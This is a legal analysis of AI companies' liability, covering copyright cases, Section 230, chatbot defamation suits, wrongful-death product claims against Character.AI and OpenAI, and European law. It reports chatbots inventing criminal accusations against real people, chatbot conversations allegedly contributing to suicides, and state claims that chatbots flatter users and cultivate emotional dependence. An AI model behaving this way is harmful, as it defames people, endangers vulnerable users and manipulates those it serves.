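Direct liability is the larger risk for AI companies, because *Cox* does not apply to it. In their complaint, Disney and Universal accuse Midjourney itself of reproducing, displaying and distributing their characters. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie".

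Whether the user or the company makes that picture depends on what lawyers call volition. A company generally infringes directly only if its own conduct, rather than a customer's use of its equipment, causes the copy. Anderson thought AI developers probably lacked the necessary volition. On that view, Midjourney resembles a copy shop where customers operate the machines.

The comparison of Midjourney to a photocopier or a Betamax recorder is weaker than it looks. Someone who uses a photocopier brings the page to copy, and a Betamax owner recorded a programme that a broadcaster was already sending. A user who types "Chewbacca" supplies one word, and the model that Midjourney trained and runs produces the fur, the face and the ammunition belt. The user did ask for the character, which is a reason to hold the user liable too, but it does not obviously excuse Midjourney.

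If Kronstadt accepts that Midjourney makes the pictures, the company will probably have to rely on fair use. The image search cases would not help it much, because Arriba and Google showed thumbnails that led people to the originals, while Midjourney gives users finished pictures they can keep.

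## Harmful answers and unsafe products, 1995–2026

Besides copyright owners, AI companies face lawsuits from people who say a chatbot called them criminals or encouraged a relative to die. Search companies faced complaints about harmful information for two decades and usually won, largely because of Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. Congress excluded intellectual property claims from Section 230, so Napster and YouTube had to rely on other rules, including the copyright safe harbours of 1998.

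When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a forecaster could reasonably have expected Section 230 to protect AI companies from liability as it had protected Google.

### Prodigy, AOL and the 1996 statute

In October 1994 someone used a bulletin board run by Prodigy, an early online service, to accuse the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The brokerage sued Prodigy for libel. Three years earlier a federal judge had ruled for a rival service, CompuServe, because it carried messages without reviewing them, as a bookshop sells books its staff haven't read. Prodigy had content guidelines, software that screened for obscenities, and board leaders who could delete posts. In May 1995 a New York judge held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for the accusation as a newspaper is for a reader's letter.

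The *Stratton Oakmont* ruling left a service that tried to moderate its message boards worse off than one that didn't. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote a bill to change that. It became law in February 1996, so a forecast based on the ruling would have lasted about nine months. The law, known as Section 230, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". It defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

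The first important appeal concerned Kenneth Zeran of Seattle. In April 1995 someone on AOL pretended to be selling T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and told buyers to call Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. He was soon getting angry calls every couple of minutes. AOL removed the first post after he complained, but others followed. Zeran argued that even a bookshop is liable if it keeps selling a book after learning that it is libellous.

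In 1997 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected AOL even after a warning. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson thought that if a complaint could make a service liable, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. A host loses the copyright safe harbour, by contrast, if it ignores a proper notice.

### Search engines and a dangerous road

Courts readily extended this protection to search. Colin O'Kroley looked himself up on Google and found an extract in which the words "indecency with a child" came just before his name. Google's software had taken the passage from a list of Texas court decisions, where a child abuse case preceded O'Kroley's own, unrelated lawsuit. He sued Google for $19.2 trillion. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Google because someone else had supplied the words and publishers ordinarily trim text.

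In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied Section 230 a little more broadly. Scam locksmiths had given vague or false locations, which Google and other search companies converted into exact pins on a map. Honest locksmiths argued that the companies had created the pins. The court held that Section 230 still applied because the companies had derived the pins from the scammers' information.

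The closest old case to a chatbot's bad advice is Lauren Rosenberg's claim against Google. A car hit her while she was following walking directions from Google Maps along a Utah highway with no pavement. Google's software had worked out the route itself. A state judge dismissed the claim in 2011, ruling that Google owed her no duty of care. The decision did not depend on Section 230.

By 2022 these rulings supported a broad prediction, that a company would not be liable when its automated system gave people harmful information, and a narrower one, that it would not be liable if someone else had written the information. Search engines wrote very little themselves, so their cases gave little basis for choosing between the two.

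### When a service becomes the author

A 2008 case had already limited websites' protection from liability for what their users post. Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to create any discriminatory profiles that resulted, because it required these answers. The site was still protected for whatever users typed into an open comments box.

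Tushnet (2026) quotes the test from the Roommates.com case, under which a site counts as a co-developer of content when it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. This test is unrelated to the copyright doctrine of material contribution that the Supreme Court discarded in *Cox*. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit decided that housing law did not cover the choice of a flatmate, so Roommates.com ultimately won. A company without Section 230 protection must still defend itself against the claim, but it may have a good defense.

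In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg in California applied the test to generative AI in two rulings about Meta, issued on the same day. Both suits concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements that lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used AI to write some of the false text. The scammers had supplied the idea, but Seeborg reasoned that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta".

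Legal commentators rarely get to compare cases this similar, with the same judge and nearly the same fraud. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests that if the ruling in *Bouck* is right, Section 230 has little application to anything new that a model writes. Goldman (2026) also reports in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the *Bouck* plaintiffs then lost in June. If Meta had made the false statements, their suit was really about securities fraud, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law.

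### Text that nobody else wrote

Section 230 protects a service only for information from "another" provider, and a chatbot's answer usually has no other author. The people who wrote the training text did not write the answer, and the user may have typed only a question. The problem is worst when a model invents an accusation, because no source contains the false part. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Cox, who co-wrote the statute, agrees that it does not protect AI companies in this situation.

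People often cite Justice Neil Gorsuch for the same view. In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, brought by the family of an American student whom Islamic State gunmen had killed in Paris. The family argued that YouTube lost its protection when it recommended the group's videos. At oral argument, Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, that this "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that it is not protected. He then said "Let's assume that's right" and went back to recommendations.

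The Court resolved *Gonzalez* that May without interpreting Section 230. Gorsuch's remark was one justice's assumption in a case about something else, so it is weak evidence of how nine justices would vote.

His verbs also point to the best argument on the other side. They come from the statute, which lists software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among the tools a protected service may provide. A model that accurately summarises a false newspaper story has arguably only digested it. Under the material contribution test, the falsehood came from the newspaper and the model added nothing to it. This is a decent argument for protecting AI summaries of search results, if they are faithful.

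Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft over an unfaithful summary by its search engine, Bing. In 2023 Bing described his career and continued with "However, Battle was sentenced" to prison for plotting to wage war on the United States. The second statement was true of a different man, Jeffrey Battle. In O'Kroley's case, two unrelated items had also appeared side by side, but the source had put them together, whereas Bing added the "However". A judge sent Battle's case to private arbitration in 2024, so no court decided whether adding that word made Microsoft an author.

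The user's role also complicates liability. Reason cites Goldman's suggestion that the law might treat the model and the person prompting it as joint creators, a status with no clear precedent.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI output. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, calls it an issue of first impression. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), two lawyers at that firm, which appeared in the suits against the chatbot company Character.AI, see courts becoming more reluctant to apply the statute early in a case. AI companies' own defenses are better evidence, and in the main defamation cases they have chosen arguments other than Section 230.

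### Defamation by chatbot

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, filed the first American libel suit against OpenAI. In May 2023 the editor of a website about guns asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group, although Walters had no connection with the case. The editor soon worked out that this was wrong and published nothing.

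According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that the editor knew the answer was false and that the company's terms warned users about errors. The judge refused in January 2024, but ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) summarised the reasons in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. A reasonable reader in the editor's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

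The facts were very favorable to OpenAI because the only known reader did not believe what he read. OpenAI won, as the broad prediction from the search era had suggested, but the judge based that result on ordinary defamation law.

Adams was deciding a harder case in Delaware. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had complained to Google in December 2023 that its chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist. He sued in October 2025 over 22 later statements, including invented rape accusations and an invented criminal record. Google did not claim that any of the statements were true. It argued that he had not alleged proper damages, identified who read the statements, or shown actual malice. Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

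Google's motion did not rely on Section 230, though the company may still raise the statute later. For the purposes of the motion, it accepted that AI output can be defamatory. Adams let the case go ahead on July 24, 2026. At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be possible. Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on the chatbot's own output, including a statement to him that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a machine he called a liar. Adams declined to assume, before seeing evidence, that the chatbot's output was never true, though a jury would presumably want better evidence than that output.

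Starbuck's most useful evidence is probably two letters that Google's legal department received in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements. In *Zeran*, warnings to AOL did not help the plaintiff because Section 230 protected the company. Where Section 230 does not apply, a warning can help to prove that a company knew about the falsehoods, so an AI company takes a legal risk by ignoring complaints.

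Starbuck had also sued Meta, which settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger case than either man. According to Baughman, in *Defamation by chatbot*, the company alleges that Google's AI summaries falsely told potential customers that the state attorney general had sued it. Baughman, who also represents Starbuck, described the case as pending. If Wolf River can produce customers who believed the summary and went elsewhere, it will have evidence of harm that Walters lacked. No American court appears to have awarded damages against an AI company for defamation yet.

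### Why the injured sue over design

People who blame a chatbot for a death mostly rely on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods. A design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits and a safer design was feasible. Under strict liability, the usual rule in many states, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about.

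Plaintiffs learned this approach from suits against social media companies. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. Three young men in Wisconsin died in 2017 after their car reached more than 110 miles an hour while one of them had the filter open. Two of the families sued Snap, saying that users believed the app would reward them for passing 100. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the parents were suing Snap for designing a dangerous product, not for publishing anyone's message.

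Claiming that a product is defectively designed does not always avoid Section 230. In 2019 the Second Circuit rejected a design claim against the dating app Grindr by a man whose former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send strangers to his home. Section 230 barred the claim because the harm came from what the ex-boyfriend had posted.

A 1991 case about mushrooms may be more helpful to a chatbot company. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that faulty software might be similar to the charts. A chatbot that tells someone which mushroom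 to eat resembles the book in some ways and the charts in others. A European Union statute partly resolves the question by treating software as a product.

### Garcia and the fall of Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among her claims.

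Character.AI's main defence was that the First Amendment gives its users a right to receive the chatbot's output, whether or not a person wrote it. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She said only that she was not ready, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for those about the ideas it expressed.

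Conway also kept the founders and Google in the case. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped represent Garcia, considered the ruling on the founders especially important because it suggests that people who build a harmful product may be personally liable for it.

No jury considered these questions. On January 7, 2026, court documents showed that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle suits over injuries to several young users, two of whom had died, according to Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway's opinion is the best-known ruling on chatbots and product liability, but it came from one district judge early in a case.

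Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

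Lawsuits were probably not the only reason the company failed. Running the chatbots was expensive, and banning minors from open-ended chats in November 2025 probably reduced revenue. No court found the company liable, so a forecaster who asked only whether plaintiffs would win a judgment would have missed most of what happened. Bankruptcy generally suspends lawsuits against a company, and people with remaining claims have to compete with its other creditors for the proceeds of the sale.

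### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help show that a safer design was feasible.

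OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. A jury could take that figure as evidence that the safeguards worked as intended, or that the system repeatedly detected the danger but continued the conversation. Unlike most product cases, chatbot cases come with a written record of nearly everything the product did.

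Seven more suits followed in November 2025, according to Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court combined twelve cases for joint handling the following February. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman chose the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is defective or legally caused any of these deaths.

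Causation may be the hardest issue for the families. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal link to anyone who had contributed to it, though there are exceptions. The link is weaker still when the user harms someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state case concerns her death and a federal case concerns his. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg, who had decided the Meta advertising cases, refused to pause the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The two courts could therefore disagree about the same conversations.

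In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This is close to the reasoning that protected Google from liability in the Utah highway case, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the words.

States have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. These accusations concern OpenAI's own statements to the public, so Section 230 does not block them, and a state suing over deception may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states also argue that OpenAI was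 trying to make people dependent on its chatbots, citing as evidence that the chatbots flatter users and mimic emotion.

### The social media cases

That last accusation comes almost directly from the litigation against Meta, which is a closer precedent for chatbots than any search case. A woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child because of their design. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million.

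Meta argued that Section 230 should defeat the verdict because K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the argument on June 9 and refused a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. The jury found negligence, so the verdict does not establish that an app is a product under strict liability law.

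Massachusetts's highest court had also ruled against Meta that spring, holding unanimously that Section 230 does not cover harm from a company's own design choices or from misleading the public about safety. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, Goldman (2026) accuses the judges of starting with the result they wanted and ignoring three decades of precedent. He may be right about their method, but a forecast has to account for what judges will do, and they have been moving in this direction for several years.

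On August 10 the Ninth Circuit reduced the statute's value further by holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not protect a company from being sued. A company that loses on this point early in a case therefore usually cannot appeal until the case ends. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, objects that the whole benefit of the law was getting rid of weak suits quickly. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, makes the same point for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Both are mainly worried about services that host users' posts. An AI company with a doubtful Section 230 defence would find it even harder to use the statute to avoid the expense of a trial.

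Meta settled with 47 states sixteen days later, during the second week of a trial, so no court had to decide whether the states were right about the law. Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and owes the rest of the headline figure of about $17 billion only if rival platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The California Attorney General says Meta also agreed to daily time limits and an overnight block for young users.

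These cases are encouraging for people suing AI companies, though less so than they first appear. Section 230 was Meta's best defence, because users supplied the posts, and it still failed before Kuhl and the Massachusetts judges. OpenAI has a weaker claim to that defence. But K.G.M. could attack features such as endless scrolling without objecting to any particular post, whereas the Raines' complaint is largely about what ChatGPT wrote. This makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that the Raines are really suing over speech.

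### State laws and Congress

Legislators have acted faster on chatbots than they did on video recorders. By April 2026, states had passed or were considering laws that restrict chatbots for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and stop them from acting as therapists, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Another California law that took effect the same month bars companies from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

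A plaintiff in California can therefore point to a statutory duty and doesn't have to rely entirely on an analogy with the Snapchat or mushroom cases. The laws don't apply to conversations from before they took effect, including Adam Raine's.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to remove Section 230's protection for generative AI. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of the same year would instead shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough technical information.

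AI companies have pressed hardest for preemption, a federal law that overrides state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) described a draft order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. President Trump signed a version in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Trump excluded child safety from the preemption he asked Congress to enact.

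Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, when unpassed bills will lapse. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. A bill on children and chatbots seems most likely to pass, since both parties have sponsored one and Trump's order left room for state laws on the subject. A general liability regime like the AI LEAD Act looks much less likely, because Durbin is retiring and the companies would probably demand preemption in return, which the Senate has already rejected almost unanimously.

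## Europe and the United Kingdom, 2007–2026

Google offered much the same search services in Brussels and Munich as in California, but under different copyright law. European countries have no general fair use defence. Their statutes list specific exceptions, such as quotation and news reporting, and a company whose use fits none of them needs permission. Google lost in Belgium but won in Germany, which suggests that fair use was not the only reason it won in America.

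### Copiepresse

Copiepresse manages rights for Belgium's French- and German-language newspapers. It sued Google over Google News, which copied headlines and opening lines, and over the cached copies of articles that Google linked to from its search results. A Brussels court ruled against Google in February 2007, and an appeals court agreed in May 2011.

Google argued that newspapers could block its crawler with a few lines of code, so those that did not had in effect agreed to the copying. The judges held that copyright requires permission in advance. They also held that an automatically generated list of extracts, with no commentary, did not count as quotation. In 2006, a federal judge in Nevada had reached the opposite conclusion about cached copies, partly because the author who sued Google had known how to opt out and had not.

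European and American law differ less on news extracts than they appear to. Meltwater, which sent its customers extracts from news stories, lost a copyright case in New York in 2013 even though American law allows fair use. A headline and opening sentence may be all a reader wants from a story, but a thumbnail is seldom all a viewer wants from an image.

The newspapers gained little from winning, so someone who had predicted the judgment correctly could still have been badly wrong about the financial result. In July 2011 Google dropped the papers from its ordinary search results too, and within days they were asking to return. In a December 2012 settlement, Google agreed to buy advertising in the papers but said it was not paying for their content.

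### The German thumbnail rulings

A German artist had put pictures of her work on her website, and Google's image search displayed them as thumbnails. On April 29, 2010, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that Google needed her permission to show the thumbnails and that the quotation exception did not apply. Google still won because the court found that she had given permission. She had posted the pictures without using the available technical means of blocking search engines, and Google could reasonably take this as consent to ordinary image search, even if she privately objected.

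In 2011 the court extended the theory to thumbnails made from unauthorised copies. If a photographer had allowed someone to post a picture openly, his consent covered thumbnails of that picture wherever the search engine found it, since software cannot tell a licensed copy from a pirated one. In 2017 the court ruled for the search service even though the owner had given no consent, because customers had taken the photographs from a password-protected website and posted them elsewhere. It reasoned that nobody could expect the service to check the legality of every picture it found.

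These results match *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*, but the American judges asked whether a thumbnail served a new purpose, while the German judges mostly asked whether the owner's conduct implied consent. The German court found another reason to allow thumbnails when consent didn't apply, which suggests that it thought image search was worth protecting. The choice of theory still matters for forecasting, because a new purpose can justify a use nobody had imagined when the work went online, while consent covers only uses the owner could have expected.

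OpenAI later lost on this point in Munich. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court held that rightsholders had not consented to the training of AI models, because training was not a usual use they had to expect.

### Google Spain

Mario Costeja González complained that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay debts. In May 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can require a search engine to remove such results if the information is no longer relevant, even if the newspaper published it lawfully and may keep it online. Google decided how its search engine used personal data, so it was responsible for that use under data protection law.

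Europe and America differ much more on search results about individuals than on copyright. Section 230 protected Google when Colin O'Kroley sued over a search result that falsely suggested he had committed a crime, while Costeja won his case against Google in Europe even though the notices about him were accurate. The technology was the same, so the different outcomes came almost entirely from the statutes.

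The ruling was hard to predict from the Court's preparatory work. In June 2013 an Advocate General, a member of the Court who recommends an answer before the judges decide, had advised that Google was not responsible. Privacy campaigners have since used data protection law to challenge chatbots. In 2025 the group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer.

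### The text and data mining exception

In 2019 the EU adopted a copyright directive with two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. One is for scientific research by universities, libraries and similar bodies. The other, in Article 4, lets anyone, including for-profit companies, copy works for mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not expressly reserved the right. For material online, the owner can opt out by machine-readable means.

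Legislators adopted roughly the arrangement for text and data mining that the Belgian judges had refused to read into the law. It also resembles the opt-out that Matthew Sag wrongly expected American judges to require Google Books to offer.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's text and data mining exception, which predates ChatGPT, covers generative AI. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* explains that the EU's AI Act assumes it does, and that the early rulings support this. Much of the litigation has therefore been about what counts as an effective opt-out by rightsholders.

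- In Amsterdam, a publisher had blocked certain well-known AI crawlers by name. The court held that this did not reserve its rights against others.
- In Hamburg, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit group that compiles image collections for AI training. The trial court thought an opt-out in ordinary language would work. In December 2025 an appeals court disagreed, because software in 2021 could not reliably act on such a sentence.
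- In Denmark, a property website first won with a similar sentence in its privacy policy, then lost on appeal.

The Hamburg ruling depended on the technology of 2021. Current language models can easily read a sentence forbidding data mining, so the same wording might be effective now.

A European forecast should start from Article 4 of the 2019 directive because it settles much of what American judges still dispute. A company does not have to show that its use is transformative, and it can qualify even if it seeks a profit. Article 4 also mentions lawful access, so anyone who read it in 2019 had a warning about pirate libraries that was missing from the American search cases.

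The United Kingdom had left the EU and did not adopt the directive. Its own exception covers only non-commercial research. The government has consulted twice since 2021 on changing it, but according to Clifford Chance it had no active proposal by mid-2026.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word when someone simply asked for them. A Munich court ruled for GEMA on November 11, 2025.

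In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. The lyrics could not be read directly in the model's files, but the judges thought the numbers in the model worked like a compressed recording, from which a machine can rebuild something close to the original. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), they accepted that the data mining exception covers the preparation of training data, but held that it does not cover copies that end up in the model.

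The Munich court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT displayed. Under the judgment, LG München I (2025), a user who provokes an output may take over control of it, but typing a simple request is not enough. The official German text lists an appeal at Munich's higher regional court without a decision date.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that Getty Images, a photo agency, had brought against Stability AI. Getty had complained about the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion and about some of the pictures it made. It dropped both claims during the trial, the first because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

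Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing. British law forbids a company to import an "article" that it knows to be an infringing copy, and Getty argued that the finished model was one. The judge ruled that it was not, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The two courts described AI models in opposite ways, but they also had different evidence. GEMA presented recognisable lyrics that the model had output, whereas, according to Clifford Chance, the London court had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any particular work. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts that American courts will find a copy inside a model only if the work is easy to extract. That test would explain both European results. It also means that a model can contain a copy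 of one song but not another, so neither ruling supports a general forecast about what models contain.

### A German court applies fair use

GEMA's second case came closest to separating the effect of the law from the effect of the facts. On July 31, 2026, the same Munich court ruled against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. Suno had trained its model in the United States on recordings taken from YouTube, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The court applied German law to the copies in Germany and American law to the training, so it had to decide whether that training was fair use.

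GEMA's staff entered each song's lyrics, title and musical style into Suno, with no instructions about the melody. The results closely resembled the originals, although GEMA needed up to 176 identical attempts to get the version it relied on. Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno.

The judges distinguished *Kelly* and *Perfect 10* because the thumbnails there had directed people to the originals, whereas people could listen to Suno's songs instead. They distinguished Google Books because its snippets could not replace a book, and the California rulings for Anthropic and Meta because the authors in those cases had no comparable output to show. Google had won the 2010 German thumbnail case, but the judges cited that ruling in GEMA's favour, reasoning that a song stored in altered form by a model is still a copy, just as a shrunken picture is.

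Suno argued that its users made the songs, much as viewers make recordings with an online recorder. The court replied that Suno's model was not a recording device, because the model, not the prompt, determined the music. It ruled against Suno on this ground without referring to the staple-article rule. Applying *Betamax* to chatbots has roughly the same weakness.

Suno lost under both German and American law on the same facts, which suggests that recognisable output mattered more than the choice between fair use and a European exception. But the German judges were interpreting American law without an expert witness, and an American court might care more about how rarely Suno produces such songs. The Munich judges thought one success in 176 attempts was enough, given that the service had 2.2 million visitors in a month. The major record labels' suits against Suno in the United States are a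 better test.

The court also said that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, training on copyrighted works falls outside the data mining exception. Taken literally, this would remove much of the protection that Article 4 seems to give AI companies. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) notes that the judgment is not final, and Suno has said it is considering an appeal.

### Like Company v. Google

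The EU's Court of Justice, which can overrule the Munich court's reading of the directive, has its first generative AI case. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google after its Gemini chatbot summarised an article about a singer who hoped to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025. The Court of Justice heard the case in March 2026 and was still deliberating as of early December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

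Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his recommendation on November 3, 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, but he answered them anyway. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he thinks Article 4 usually permits training, but not on material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. Meta won in California despite using such libraries, so a European court that followed him could reach the opposite result on similar facts.

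Szpunar takes a stricter view of chatbots that answer questions using news articles they fetch. The 2019 directive gave press publishers a separate right over the online use of their publications. In *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Rijo (2026) writes that a chatbot can breach this right by giving an answer that lets readers skip the article, or by taking text from behind a paywall. Anyone may still repeat the facts in an article. The test of whether an answer lets readers skip the article is close to the one in the American search cases.

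The Court often follows its Advocates General, but it did not in *Google Spain*. It may also agree with Szpunar that the training questions are hypothetical and leave them unanswered. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, describes some of his views on them as provisional. The case is fairly unlikely to settle the law of AI training in Europe.

The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel raises a different objection in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026). He counts 34 assumptions about markets in the recommendation, 18 of them without a source, and singles out the assumption that publishers can bargain with Google. The Belgian newspapers' experience in 2011 supports him, because they had won in court and still needed to appear in Google's search results. A ruling for Like Company might therefore create a right to payment that few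 publishers can use.

### Liability for harm

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who claim that someone's fault led an AI system to injure them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so later that year, so forecasts that relied on the proposal to predict the coming liability regime were wrong.

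The EU did pass a less noticed revision of its product liability law in 2024. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows it is likely. The law covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to reputation.

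American judges are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. The European law settles that question but leaves liability for harm caused by words unclear. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, much as an American court had held about the mushroom encyclopedia. The preamble to the new law likewise says that information is not a product. A family suing over a chatbot would therefore do better to challenge the chatbot's design, such as missing safeguards for minors, than a particular piece of advice.

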